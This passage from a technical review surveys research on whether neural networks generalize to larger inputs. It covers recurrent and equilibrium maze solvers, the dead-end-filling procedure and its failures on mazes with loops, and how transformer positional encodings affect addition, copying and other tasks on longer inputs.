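In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed that a general property, which they call path independence, explains this kind of recovery. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same state, or the same cycle of states, wherever it starts. For example, the rule $x_{t+1} = (x_t + 1)/2$ is path independent because it approaches 1 from any starting value, while $x_{t+1} = x_t + 1$ is not, because its value always depends on the start and the number of steps. They hypothesize that, among networks that fit the training data, path-independent ones make better use of extra repetitions.

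They measure the property by running a network on several inputs, then rerunning it on each input from the final state it reached on another. The asymptotic alignment score is the average cosine similarity between the two final states for the same input, and a score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. This test is close to the feature swap of Bansal and colleagues, but it compares internal states instead of answers.

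On 13 × 13 mazes, one network had a score of 1.00 and solved every maze, while another had a score of 0.32 and solved 87%. Anil and colleagues then searched for starting states that would make each network fail. From those states, the first network still solved every maze, but the second solved none. On 25 × 25 mazes, two networks with scores of 0.99 solved 99.88% and 100% of the mazes.

The correlation could have another cause, so they retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in ways meant to change path independence. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the alignment score and the accuracy, and so did varying the number of repetitions. Penalizing the networks for reaching similar states from different starts lowered both. These results make a causal link more plausible, but the first two changes could also help by making training more varied, and the penalty might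 interfere with learning in other ways.

Path independence also does not imply correctness. A network that always settled on the route given by "go down if you can, otherwise right" could have a perfect alignment score and still fail on most large mazes. Path independence helps explain how a network can run for thousands of repetitions without its output degrading, but it does not establish what the network computes.

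### Chess, where the board stays the same size

For chess, Bansal and colleagues trained networks to find the best next move on the 600,000 easiest puzzles and tested them on the next 100,000 in difficulty. Networks with both remedies solved 94% of new puzzles at the training difficulty and 83% at the higher one, while feed-forward networks fell from 83% to 61%. The remedies still helped on even harder puzzles, but Bansal and colleagues noted an apparent limit on how far the networks could generalize.

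Extra repetitions helped much less than they did in mazes. The networks with both remedies peaked at 57 repetitions and those with recall alone at 29, yet their best scores differed by only 0.6 percentage points. If the harder puzzles just needed more of the same steps as the easy ones, running longer would probably have helped more. The harder puzzles may need knowledge that the easy ones did not provide, or the ratings may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs, as Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledged.

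Another reason the chess results are hard to interpret is that the averages exclude about half of the networks, which missed the 99% training criterion. Still, the results suggest that some of the large improvement on mazes comes from applying a local step over a larger area. In chess, even 30 repetitions are far more than enough to carry information across the board, so running longer cannot help in that way.

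### Writing out a route

Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) argued that the usual maze task is too easy because a network that labels each pixel as path or not path can use a local procedure, without working out an ordered route. Their Continuous Thought Machine must instead produce a list of up to 100 moves (left, right, up, down or wait). It is a recurrent network that attends to different parts of the picture over a series of internal steps. It receives no positional encoding, partly so that it can accept larger pictures.

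Darlow and colleagues trained the model on 39 × 39 mazes. For routes of more than 100 moves, they ran it once, moved the start to the last valid position on its route, and ran it again. With this method, the model was almost perfect on 39 × 39 mazes at every route length, but its accuracy tapered off on 99 × 99 mazes. They suggest this is probably because the start and goal are farther apart.

Restarting the network keeps the number of moves per run within the training range, so the experimenters' outer loop does part of the extrapolation. Restarting does not limit the lookahead needed at a fork, where the right passage may depend on dead ends and detours much longer than 100 steps. Larger mazes have room for more of these. The decline at 99 × 99 could come from either greater distance or greater lookahead, and the test does not separate them.

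Darlow and colleagues also let the network run for twice as many internal steps as in training. In their examples, its attention continued along the correct route beyond the 100 moves it could output. They took this as a sign that it had learned a general procedure instead of memorizing the training data. The result is evidence against memorization, but many procedures could produce attention that follows a corridor, including ones that sometimes choose the wrong branch.

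### Results from 2026

The best recent result on the original mazes comes from a cellular automaton with about 10,000 parameters, compared with 784,000 in the network of Bansal and colleagues. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained it on the same 9 × 9 mazes in three minutes. It scored 100.0% on 10,000 mazes of 59 × 59 and on 1,000 mazes of 201 × 201.

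At each step, a cell sees only itself and its eight neighbours, so information moves slowly, and the largest mazes took 13,000 steps. Training often resumed from states that the automaton had reached earlier, as in the progressive loss. Etcheverry and colleagues also added noise, erased patches of cells and sometimes replaced the maze with another while keeping the current state. This trained the automaton for the kind of recovery that Bansal and colleagues had only tested for. When they left out these disturbances or the saved states, the automaton generalized less well to larger mazes.

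They describe what the automaton learned as a "seemingly exact" pathfinding algorithm. Activity first spreads along the corridors, and then waves travel back from the dead ends, erasing those corridors until only the path remains. The perfect score on 1,000 large mazes makes it quite plausible that the procedure is exact for this class of maze. It may not be search, though, since dead-end filling also erases corridors from their dead ends inwards. The design also provides part of the solution. Wall cells never change their state, so the automaton does not have to learn to stop information from passing through walls.

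*Metriplector* (2026) reports that a network trained on 250 mazes of 15 × 15 reached an F1 score of 0.95 to 0.99 on mazes of 39 × 39. F1 gives partial credit for a partly correct path, so these scores are not comparable with the share of mazes solved exactly. The designers added a scaling to keep the network's equations balanced across grid sizes. An earlier version, listed without that scaling, scored perfectly at 15 × 15 but only 0.43 at 39 × 39. Much of the adjustment to size therefore appears to have come from the designers rather than from training.

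### What the researchers concluded, and what they kept constant

Schwarzschild and colleagues said their results raised the question of whether learned models can generalize as classical algorithms do, and that they had no definitive answer. Bansal and colleagues went further, writing that in some cases the learned algorithms appear able to solve problems of arbitrary size, though they limited their findings to the tasks they had studied.

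The maze results strongly support the narrower conclusion that some of these networks can solve mazes far larger than those they were trained on, if the mazes are of the same kind, by repeating a step that remains stable for thousands of repetitions. But the same depth-first generator produced the mazes at every size, so a procedure that fails on mazes with loops could score as well as one that works on all mazes. Each accuracy figure is also an average over mazes of one size, which mixes short routes with long ones.

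Changing the generator is not difficult. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a network trained on 30 × 30 mazes and then tested on 1,000 mazes of the same size from a generator based on Prim's algorithm, which produces different corridors and wall density. The network found a valid path in all of them and a shortest path in 99.4%. The experiments from 9 × 9 to 801 × 801 instead changed the size and kept the structure fixed.

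## The same maze networks on loops and open starting points

The mazes that Bansal and colleagues used had no loops and always started in a dead end, a cell with a single open passage. Knutson and colleagues tested the trained network both on mazes like these and on mazes without the restrictions. It solved every maze of the original kind in their sample, at sizes up to 99 × 99. But it failed on 28% of mazes of the training size when the start could have several open passages, and it did even worse on mazes with loops. A change in the kind of test instance but not its size is a structural shift.

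### Three separate changes

Knutson and colleagues studied two networks with about 780,000 parameters each, both trained on the same 9 × 9 mazes. One was the recurrent network of Bansal and colleagues, with recall and the progressive loss. The other was an equilibrium network from Anil and colleagues. It uses a numerical solver to look for features $u^*$ that its repeated block $T$ leaves unchanged for a given maze $x$,

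$$u^* = T(u^*, x),$$

and computes its answer from those features.

The researchers varied the size of the mazes, the number of open passages at the start, and the number of loops. To add loops, they generated a loop-free maze and then removed each wall between neighbouring cells with probability $p$, which they call percolation. Every removed wall creates a loop, because the cells on either side already had a path between them. A 9 × 9 maze is a 5 × 5 lattice of cells with 40 pairs of neighbours. A loop-free maze connects 24 of these pairs and leaves walls between the other 16, so the chance that it remains free of loops is $(1-p)^{16}$, or about 85% at $p = 0.01$ and 19% at $p = 0.1$.

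They counted an output as correct only if it was a valid path of the shortest possible length. If a maze had several shortest paths, any of them counted as correct.

Both networks did well on larger mazes of the original kind. With 3,000 repetitions, the recurrent network solved all 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. The equilibrium network was almost perfect on smaller mazes but got worse above 59 × 59.

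The equilibrium network's score also depended heavily on a solver setting that limits how many earlier states the solver can use. Knutson and colleagues found that with a limit of 40, apparently the original value, the network failed on every 49 × 49 maze. Raising the limit to 1,000 required more memory but greatly improved accuracy. The network's weights were the same in both cases, but someone who had tested only the lower limit might have concluded that it had not learned a procedure that works on larger mazes.

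### Open starts

On 9 × 9 mazes, choosing the start at random from almost all cells reduced the recurrent network's accuracy from 100% to 72% and the equilibrium network's from 100% to 94%. These mazes still had no loops, so each had exactly one correct path.

The 72% accuracy includes mazes where the randomly chosen start is still a dead end, so accuracy on the other mazes is lower. For example, if a fifth of the starts were dead ends and the network solved all of those mazes, its accuracy on the rest would be 65%. Knutson and colleagues found that both networks became less accurate with each additional open passage at the start, up to the maximum of four.

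The share of failures stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew. By contrast, the rule from the first section that chooses correctly at 90% of forks fails more often on larger mazes because they have more forks. A maze of any size has only one start, so a weakness there has one chance to cause an error, and making the mazes larger doesn't expose it. The recurrent network scores 100% at every size when the starts are dead ends, but already fails at the smallest size when they are random.

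Knutson and colleagues note in an appendix that many of the errors were in the start cell or right next to it. Some outputs were only one or two pixels away from the correct path, while others were missing large parts of it. The researchers found no clear pattern that separated the mazes the networks solved from those they did not.

### Dead-end filling by hand

The recurrent network's failures followed a much clearer pattern on mazes with loops. It left the loops in its answer, as dead-end filling does. On the nine-cell maze from the first section, with start a and goal i, walling up dead ends left the correct path a, b, e, h, i.

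The rule also works with an open start. If the start is at b, which has three open passages, then a becomes an ordinary dead end. The rule removes a, f and g, then c and d, and leaves the correct path b, e, h, i.

Removing the wall between e and f creates a loop:

```
a---b---c
    |   |
d---e---f
|   |
g   h---i
```

With the start back at a, the rule removes g and then d. It stops there because cells b, c, f and e form a ring, so each of them will always have at least two open passages. The output contains seven cells, although the shortest path is still a, b, e, h, i. Cells c and h both have two open passages but only h belongs in the answer, so counting passages is not enough to distinguish them. That requires knowing that e is two steps from the goal and c is four.

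Dead-end filling therefore gives a wrong answer on every maze that contains a loop. Its accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes would be $(1-p)^{16}$. At $p = 0.01$, it would solve about 0.02% of 59 × 59 mazes, which have 841 removable walls.

The recurrent network's accuracy also fell quickly as percolation rose, and running it for more than 30 repetitions did not help, as one would expect if the procedure had already finished with the wrong answer. In the 2024 first version of their paper, Knutson and colleagues reported that both networks failed on any maze with a loop.

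### Agreement on 143,000 mazes

Knutson and colleagues tested the resemblance by programming dead-end filling and comparing its output with the recurrent network's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including many where both were wrong.

The errors the network shares with dead-end filling are more informative than the correct answers they share. A loop-free maze has only one correct answer, so every method that solves it agrees with dead-end filling. There are many possible wrong answers, so the network would be unlikely to keep producing the same one as dead-end filling unless it was doing something similar. The researchers cite a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and others as some evidence that the intermediate steps agree too.

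Dead-end filling would have solved all of the mazes with open starts, but the network failed on more than a quarter of them. The researchers conclude that it approximately learned dead-end filling and that the resemblance holds when the start is a dead end. The equilibrium network gave exactly the same answer as dead-end filling much less often. Its answers usually looked like those of dead-end filling with some segments missing, particularly on large mazes and mazes with many loops.

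The paper calls dead-end filling an algorithm, while Knutson and colleagues call it a heuristic in a summary of a January 2026 talk. Both terms are reasonable, because it is an algorithm for loop-free mazes and a heuristic for mazes in general. Whether a network that followed it exactly would have "learned an algorithm" therefore depends on which class of mazes is meant.

### The path frame by frame

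The FAR AI researcher who was looking for networks that plan had come to a similar view by watching one of them at work. He trained the design of Bansal and colleagues on 9 × 9 mazes, ran it on a 33 × 33 maze and plotted its output after each of 40 repetitions. From these pictures, he inferred roughly this procedure:

1. Find the clear dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three sides.
2. Mark the start and the goal as path, and the dead ends as not path.
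3. Spread these marks along the corridors.
4. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived from all branches but one. If any of them is a path mark, continue into the last branch with a path mark. Otherwise, continue with a mark for not path.

He then recognized this as dead-end filling. In a loop-free maze, every junction eventually receives the marks it needs. In the looped maze above, some junctions never do. Junction b receives a mark from a but also needs one from c or e. Junction e receives marks from d and h but also needs one from b or f. Neither can continue until the other does.

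This procedure would also explain some of the trouble with open starts. If the start is a dead end, the only corridor leading out of it must be part of the path, so a path mark can safely spread along it. If the start has three open passages, two of them are wrong turns, and path marks would spread into those as well. This fits the errors in and around the start cell, but not the missing stretches of path elsewhere. The explanation is only a guess, because the procedure itself is an interpretation of one run on one maze.

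The researcher considered the network technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any start to any goal, but he thought its range of goals was too limited for it to be of much use in studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Calling it an optimizer is itself debatable, since dead-end filling does no search and so would probably not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

### Eighteen parameters are enough

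A model needs few parameters and little training to learn this procedure. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained an 18-parameter model in 0.13 seconds on one graphics processor. It solved all 1,000 of its 30 × 30 test mazes, each with a unique path.

The model gives every pattern of "on" and "off" cells a number called its energy, which depends on pairs of cells within a 3 × 3 window. It starts with all open cells on and repeatedly switches a cell if that lowers the energy. From there, each move turns off one dead end, so the model carries out dead-end filling. The result depends on this starting point because, on all the mazes used for development, a board with every free cell off had a lower energy than the correct answer. The model succeeds by stopping before it reaches that board.

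On another set of 1,000 mazes, which contained loops, the same kind of model solved none. Hoover and colleagues explain that the choice between two sides of a loop depends on distances to the goal, and the model has nowhere to store them. They therefore gave each open cell $i$ an additional value $z_i$ and updated it by

$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{m}\Big(g_i + \sum_{j} z_j\Big).$$

The sum runs over the open neighbours of $i$, $g_i$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and $m$ is a learned number greater than 4. Because each update divides by $m$, the values shrink with distance from the goal. In the looped maze above, e ends up with a larger value than c, information that dead-end filling lacked. The extended model has 29 parameters and solved 999 of the 1,000 mazes in each of three training runs.

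This is strong evidence that the failure on loops comes from the procedure and not from a peculiarity of convolutional networks. It also weakens the case for inferring search from success on planning tasks. Even the extended model keeps no list of candidate routes; it computes something like a distance for every cell and then prunes. Solving mazes with loops would therefore not show that a network searches either.

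Mazes with many loops are also hard to score. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), a maze in this second set can have between $10^4$ and $10^{10}$ equally short paths, but the answer key contains only one. Hoover and colleagues therefore let their model learn a preference for certain directions, to match how the key breaks ties. Etcheverry and colleagues point out the same ambiguity, and *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* handles it by scoring whether a path is valid separately from whether it is optimal. Without such adjustments, a network could lose marks for choosing a different shortest path, even if it can deal with loops.

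### Networks that never settle

Bansal and colleagues had suggested that their network generalizes because its features converge to a fixed point, a state that further repetitions don't change. Knutson and colleagues checked this by recording the features from repetition 3,001 to 3,400 on 100 loop-free mazes of each size.

They used topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a cloud of points. In effect, the method places a small ball around each recorded state, then counts the separate pieces the balls form and the holes in those pieces. A network that has settled produces one piece with no hole. A network that alternates between two states produces two pieces with no holes, and one that alternates between two closed loops of states produces two pieces with a hole in each.

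The equilibrium network settled on a fixed point every time. The recurrent network did so in only 15 of the 100 mazes at 9 × 9 and in none at larger sizes. It usually alternated between two states, in 79 mazes at 9 × 9 and in 88 to 100 at each larger size up to 59 × 59. In a few of the larger mazes it alternated between two loops.

Yet the recurrent network solved every maze. This is possible because the final layers turn a large array of features into a simple picture, and two different arrays can give the same picture. The equilibrium network reached a fixed point on all the 69 × 69 mazes but still got some of them wrong. So a fixed point is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. Anil and colleagues' definition of path independence allows for the cycles.

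Cycles matter in practice because people often stop a recurrent network once its features barely change between repetitions. A network that alternates between two distant states would never meet that condition, even if its answer had been correct for thousands of repetitions.

### Adding loops to the training mazes

An obvious remedy is to train on mazes with loops. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes at six percolation values from 0 to 0.99. They used the recurrent design, a simpler equilibrium network, and a 30-layer feed-forward network. They tested each on 1,000 mazes for every combination of size and percolation.

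Overall accuracy jumped when training percolation rose from 0 to 0.01, especially for the recurrent network, even though only about 15% of the 9 × 9 training mazes contain a loop at 0.01. Knutson (2025), in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, interprets the jump as a switch in the algorithm that the model is learning to emulate.

But the new networks were worse at solving mazes larger than those they were trained on. The recurrent network trained without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. As training percolation rose, overall accuracy improved, but the networks handled larger mazes less well. The new networks' answers were also less consistent, and the researchers could not match them to any known algorithm that the networks might have switched to. They found it hard to say with confidence that any of these networks behaved algorithmically.

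Removing walls creates shortcuts, which may be one reason for the decline. In a loop-free 9 × 9 maze, a path can take up to 24 moves from cell to cell. With nearly all the walls gone, the shortest path between any two cells rarely takes more than 8, so training on such mazes involves less computation over long distances. The test also becomes harder in both size and number of loops, because a 29 × 29 maze has 196 removable walls instead of 16 and so contains about 12 times as many loops at the same percolation. Comparing mazes with equal numbers of loops would help separate the effects of size and structure.

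The comparison also seems to rest on one training run for each combination of design and percolation value, since Knutson and colleagues estimate about 10 hours of computing per combination and 180 hours in total for 18 combinations. Esteves and colleagues found that the recurrent design varied considerably between seeds, so a single run could be misleading at any one percolation value. The overall trend is less likely to be due to chance because it spans several values and two designs.

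### A different goal, or an unanswered question?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures. This happens when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, because that goal and the intended one required the same behaviour in training. For example, Hubinger and colleagues' agent learned to reach red objects instead of doors. Here, the intended goal would be to find a shortest path, and the learned one would be something like marking whatever remains after removing the dead ends, which gives the same picture on loop-free mazes.

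The main objection is that the training data never specified what to do about loops. Knutson and colleagues made this point themselves in the first version of the paper, calling the task ill-posed on such mazes because the networks had learned to find the unique path and a maze with a loop may not have one. They added that a person would probably reinterpret the task as finding a shortest path, or any path, and solve it. But nothing in the training examples favours that reinterpretation over marking every possible route.

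The new networks provide some support for this objection. The simpler equilibrium network, when trained only on mazes without loops, solved mazes with loops better than the other designs. In one example it found a shortest path, and in another a valid path of length 11 where the shortest had length 8. Different designs trained on the same kind of data therefore behaved differently on loops, as one would expect if the data did not determine how to handle them.

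This does not rule out goal misgeneralization, because it can only happen when the training data fail to distinguish between goals. A better reason to doubt it is that it is hard to state a sensible goal that the recurrent network achieves on mazes with loops. Suppose a wrong turn leads down a long corridor to a ring. Dead-end filling would keep the corridor and the ring, even though no direct route to the goal passes through them. That looks more like a procedure being used on mazes for which it is not correct than like competent pursuit of another goal.

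Neither account explains the results on mazes with open starting points. Those mazes have exactly one path, so the task is as well defined as it was in training, and dead-end filling would solve them. Outputs with a wrong pixel beside the start, or with a stretch of the path missing, do not fit any obvious alternative goal. They look like ordinary errors on a kind of input absent from the training set.

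## Transformers on longer sequences and the role of positional encodings

Longer inputs contain positions that never occurred in training, so a transformer can fail on them for a reason unrelated to the procedure it learned. For example, a network that adds correctly but finds digits by their position numbers may pick the wrong digits in a longer sum. The maze networks mostly avoid this problem because each filter processes a small patch of the image, which looks much the same in a maze of any size.

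A low score on longer sequences can mean that the network did not generalize the task, could not handle the new positions, or both. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) points out that the usual test does not separate these two causes.

### Marking position in a short sum

In an attention layer, each token $i$ gives a score $a_{ij}$ to every token $j$ it can draw on, then takes a weighted average:

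$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{a_{ik}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j.$$

The layer computes the lists of numbers $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ from the tokens. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which keeps each token from using later ones. Language models need it because they generate text one token at a time.

Apart from the mask, nothing in this formula depends on order. Two 3s in different columns of a sum get the same score in the first layer, although they stand for different amounts. Positional encodings add the missing information. Take a transformer that has trained on sums of up to two digits and now receives a sum of four:

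```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
           5  3  +  2  6  =  7  9

position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14
           5  3  1  4  +  2  6  0  3  =  7  9  1  7
```

| Encoding | What it adds | What happens in the longer sum |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | A trained vector $p_i$, added to the token at position $i$ | The vectors for positions 9 to 14 are missing or untrained |
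| Sinusoidal absolute | A fixed vector $p_i$ of values such as $\sin(i/c)$ and $\cos(i/c)$ for many constants $c$ | The formula gives vectors for positions 9 to 14, but the network has never used them |
| Relative (T5) | A learned number $r_{\min(i-j,\,K)}$, added to the score $a_{ij}$ | With $K = 6$, distance 9 gets the same number as distance 6 |
| Relative (ALiBi) | A penalty $-r(i-j)$, added to the score | Distant tokens get larger penalties than any in training |
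| Rotary | Rotations of $q_i$ and $k_j$ by angles proportional to $i$ and $j$, so that the score depends on $i-j$ | Distance 9 gives a combination of angles that never occurred in training |
| Randomized | Random position numbers up to a large limit $L$, in increasing order, in place of 1, 2, 3, … | All the numbers have occurred in training, but they now lie closer together |
| None | Nothing | No new signal enters, but the mask still carries information about position |

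The longer sum also requires the network to look farther back. To write the first digit of the answer, the network must use the leading digits of the two numbers, 5 and 2. Counting back from the equals sign, these digits are 5 and 2 positions away in the short sum, and 9 and 4 positions away in the long one. With $n$ digits, the distances are $2n+1$ and $n$. A network that learned to add whichever digits are 5 and 2 positions back would be right on every two-digit sum without carries, but would read the wrong digits in a longer sum.

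*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) analyses this problem for a single attention head that uses only position. It proves that, under some technical conditions, what such a head learns with a relative encoding carries over to longer inputs only if the required distance settles on one value. Looking at the previous token meets this condition, but copying and reversing a string do not, because the distances grow with the string. In 2,625 measurements on trained networks, the theory perfectly separated the combinations of task and encoding that generalized from those that did not. The theory does not cover addition, where the answer also depends on the digits themselves, but the distances in the sum above grow in the same way.

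### Position without an encoding

A transformer with a causal mask can compute token positions without a positional encoding. Suppose every input begins with a start token, and one attention head gives all tokens the same score. At position $i$, the head averages the values of $i$ tokens. If the value is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others, the head outputs $1/i$. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proved that a suitable first layer can recover every token's absolute position, and that later layers can then compute relative distances. Without the mask, every token would average over the whole input, and the network could not tell one order from another.

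But the value $1/i$ also changes with length. It drops by 1/56 between positions 7 and 8, but by only about 1/250,000 between positions 499 and 500, so a network that relies on it will have trouble distinguishing adjacent positions late in a long sequence. Even without unfamiliar encodings as input, the network still produces unfamiliar internal values on longer sequences. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that was trained without an encoding on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its predictions got worse on longer text, though it performed better there than a comparable model with a rotary encoding.

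### Attention spread over more tokens

Longer inputs also dilute attention. Suppose one token holds the digit that the network needs, and its score is 5 higher than the score of every other token. Among $n$ tokens, its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1},$$

which is 79% for $n = 40$ and 23% for $n = 500$. The right token still has by far the largest weight at length 500, but more than three quarters of the average now comes from other tokens.

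Multiplying all attention scores by the logarithm of the input length counteracts this dilution. With this scaling, the same token's weight rises from 79% at length 40 to about 90% at length 500. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) assume this scaling in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, but standard attention lacks it. A new positional encoding therefore does not remove every problem caused by length alone.

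### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained transformers with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. They used three seeds for each combination of task and positional encoding. On most tasks, they trained on lengths 1 to 20 and tested on lengths 1 to 40. Most networks were almost perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the networks without a positional encoding ranked best on average, closely followed by those with T5's relative encoding. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and the sinusoidal and rotary encodings did poorly. Because these ranks are relative, even the top-ranked networks could fail badly on a given task.

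Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, tested more directly how much of the failure comes from unseen positions. They trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. For the randomized encodings, they drew position numbers between 1 and 2,048 and sorted them in increasing order. The table gives the average accuracy of the best of 30 runs for some of their 15 tasks. Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks shown.

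| Task | No encoding | Relative | Relative, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a symbol missing from a repeated string | 53% | 54% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | 53% | 58% | 95% |
| Sort | 24% | 92% | 100% |
| Copy a string | 53% | 52% | 75% |
| Add binary numbers | 50% | 54% | 65% |
| Parity | 52% | 52% | 52% |

With ordinary positional encodings, the network that reversed strings did only a little better than guessing. With different position numbers and the same training lengths, it got 95% of the symbols right, so most of the failure came from the encoding. The first result alone could have been misread as evidence that the network had learned nothing general. Changing the position numbers made no difference on parity and helped only a little on addition. The 65% score on addition is the share of individual bits that were correct, so very few long sums can have been entirely right.

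Networks without a positional encoding did much worse in the experiments of Ruoss and colleagues than in those of Kazemnejad and colleagues, probably because Ruoss and colleagues used transformers without a causal mask. With neither a mask nor an encoding, the networks could not recover the order of the tokens.

Short and long inputs still differ under random positions, because the average gap between neighbouring position numbers is about 50 in a sequence of 40 tokens and about 4 in a sequence of 500. The designer also has to choose a maximum position number above the longest test length before training.

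Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, changed the input instead, adding index hints that give digits in the same column the same label. For example, 53 + 26 = 79 becomes a5 b3 + a2 b6 = a7 b9. The network can then locate the digits for column a by matching the label to its earlier copies, however far back they are.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* combines index hints with three other aids. The digits appear in reverse order, so that the network works out each carry before it needs it. The position numbers are random. The relative encoding, called FIRE, adds a bias to the score that depends on

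$$\frac{\log(c(i-j)+1)}{\log(c\max(L,i)+1)},$$

where $c$ and $L$ are learned. This ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any length. The best of ten networks trained on sums of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Without index hints, networks with every encoding failed on longer sums, and those with FIRE even did badly on 40-digit ones.

The variation between seeds mentioned earlier occurred even though all ten networks reached almost zero training loss and were perfect at the training lengths. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, was enough to cause it. A network's performance at the training lengths therefore did not predict its performance on longer sums.

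Generalization also depended on the training length. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not generalize at all. Training on up to 20 digits was enough for sums of about 25 digits, and training on up to 30 and 40 raised this to 45 and 100, so an experiment that stopped at 30 would have made the method look much weaker.

### What later experiments changed

Nevermann and Gros removed unseen positions from the test by keeping every input at 256 tokens. They trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 positions. Accuracy still fell when the delay was shorter or longer than in training. Networks without a positional encoding did best and those with a rotary encoding did worst. So even when every position is familiar, a network can fail because it has never had to connect tokens at a given distance.

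Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence for addition in *Extrapolation by Association*. Their transformers used a rotary encoding and reversed digits. Those trained only on sums of up to 16 digits struggled with longer ones. Other networks were also trained on two related tasks with up to 32 digits, adding each column without carrying and marking where the carries occur. The best of these could do full addition at the longer lengths. Training on long inputs was not enough by itself, because addition did not improve in this way when the extra task was copying the first number, written in the same format.

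This complicates the test for any network trained on more than one task. It would be misleading to describe a network as "trained on up to 16 digits" if it had practised the parts of addition on 32. Cai and colleagues also found that the more general text a language model had been pretrained on, the better it handled longer sums or mazes after fine-tuning on short ones. Large language models have trained on so much data that it's often impossible to say which lengths are new to them.

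In October 2026, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson published a much broader comparison of encodings, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained networks for every combination of nine encodings, three network sizes and 34 task versions, using five seeds for each. Training inputs ranged in size from 8 to 32, and test inputs went up to 256. A task counted as solved if at least one network scored 90% or more at every tested size. For most tasks, always giving the most common answer would score 0.

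The best choice of encoding depended on the task. Sinusoidal encodings worked for looking up the symbol at a given address, and relative encodings worked for finding what had followed the previous occurrence of a symbol. The only network that could keep track of brackets nested to any depth had no encoding, and it was one of five seeds in one of 27 combinations of encoding and size. The 2023 ranking, in which transformers without an encoding came first, therefore does not hold in general. A failure with one encoding is weak evidence that transformers cannot learn a task.

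### The RASP-L conjecture

Positional encodings do not explain why transformers extrapolate on some tasks and not on others. Zhou and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the tasks themselves. They packed several short examples into each training window and shifted them at random so that every position vector was trained, which removes much of the confound from untrained position vectors.

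Their proposal uses RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can change each token separately and let each token collect information from earlier tokens that meet some condition. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them. Zhou and colleagues ruled this out because a representation of positions that allows halving up to length 20 probably won't work at length 50.

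They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if:

1. a single transformer with fixed weights can do the task at every length;
2. the solution is simple enough to write in RASP-L;
3. the training data rule out any shorter RASP-L program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The third condition concerns the shortcuts that a test on larger instances is supposed to expose. If a shorter program fits all the training data, the conjecture gives no reason to expect the network to learn the longer, correct one. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to count from one number to another. Networks trained on sequences of only one length did not generalize at all, while those trained on all lengths up to 60 were almost perfect up to length 150.

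Whether a network can copy strings longer than those it was trained on can depend on whether symbols repeat. If no symbol occurs twice, the network can find the current symbol in the original string and write the one that follows it. Networks trained on such strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string contains only two different symbols, this method fails because symbols repeat, and the network has to keep exact track of its position. Networks trained on this version failed to generalize to longer strings.

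Sorting and finding the most common symbol also have short programs, and networks generalized on both. Addition and parity have no short programs, and networks did no better than guessing on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training. The predictions were accurate, but Zhou and colleagues themselves judged which tasks had simple programs, and they say that finding the shortest program is probably intractable. They also do not claim that the trained weights carry out the program, so a correct prediction is not evidence about what happens inside a network.

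### Addition and parity

Addition is hard to write in RASP-L because finding the two digits of a column requires arithmetic with positions, and because carries run from right to left while the network writes from left to right. Index hints solve the first problem, and writing the answer backwards solves the second. With both changes, most networks trained on more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums, even when a carry ran through every column.

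When Zhou and colleagues kept the hints but wrote the answer in the usual order, the networks generalized on random sums but failed completely on sums with the longest possible carries. As with the Neural GPU, testing only on random sums would have missed this failure. The networks could handle long carries after training on data in which carries of every length were equally common.

This also weakens a conclusion in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. That paper reports that errors were about equally common with and without carries, and infers that carries are not a major obstacle. Its test sums were random, so they almost never contained a long carry. The conclusion may still be right for reversed digits, but random sums are a poor test of it.

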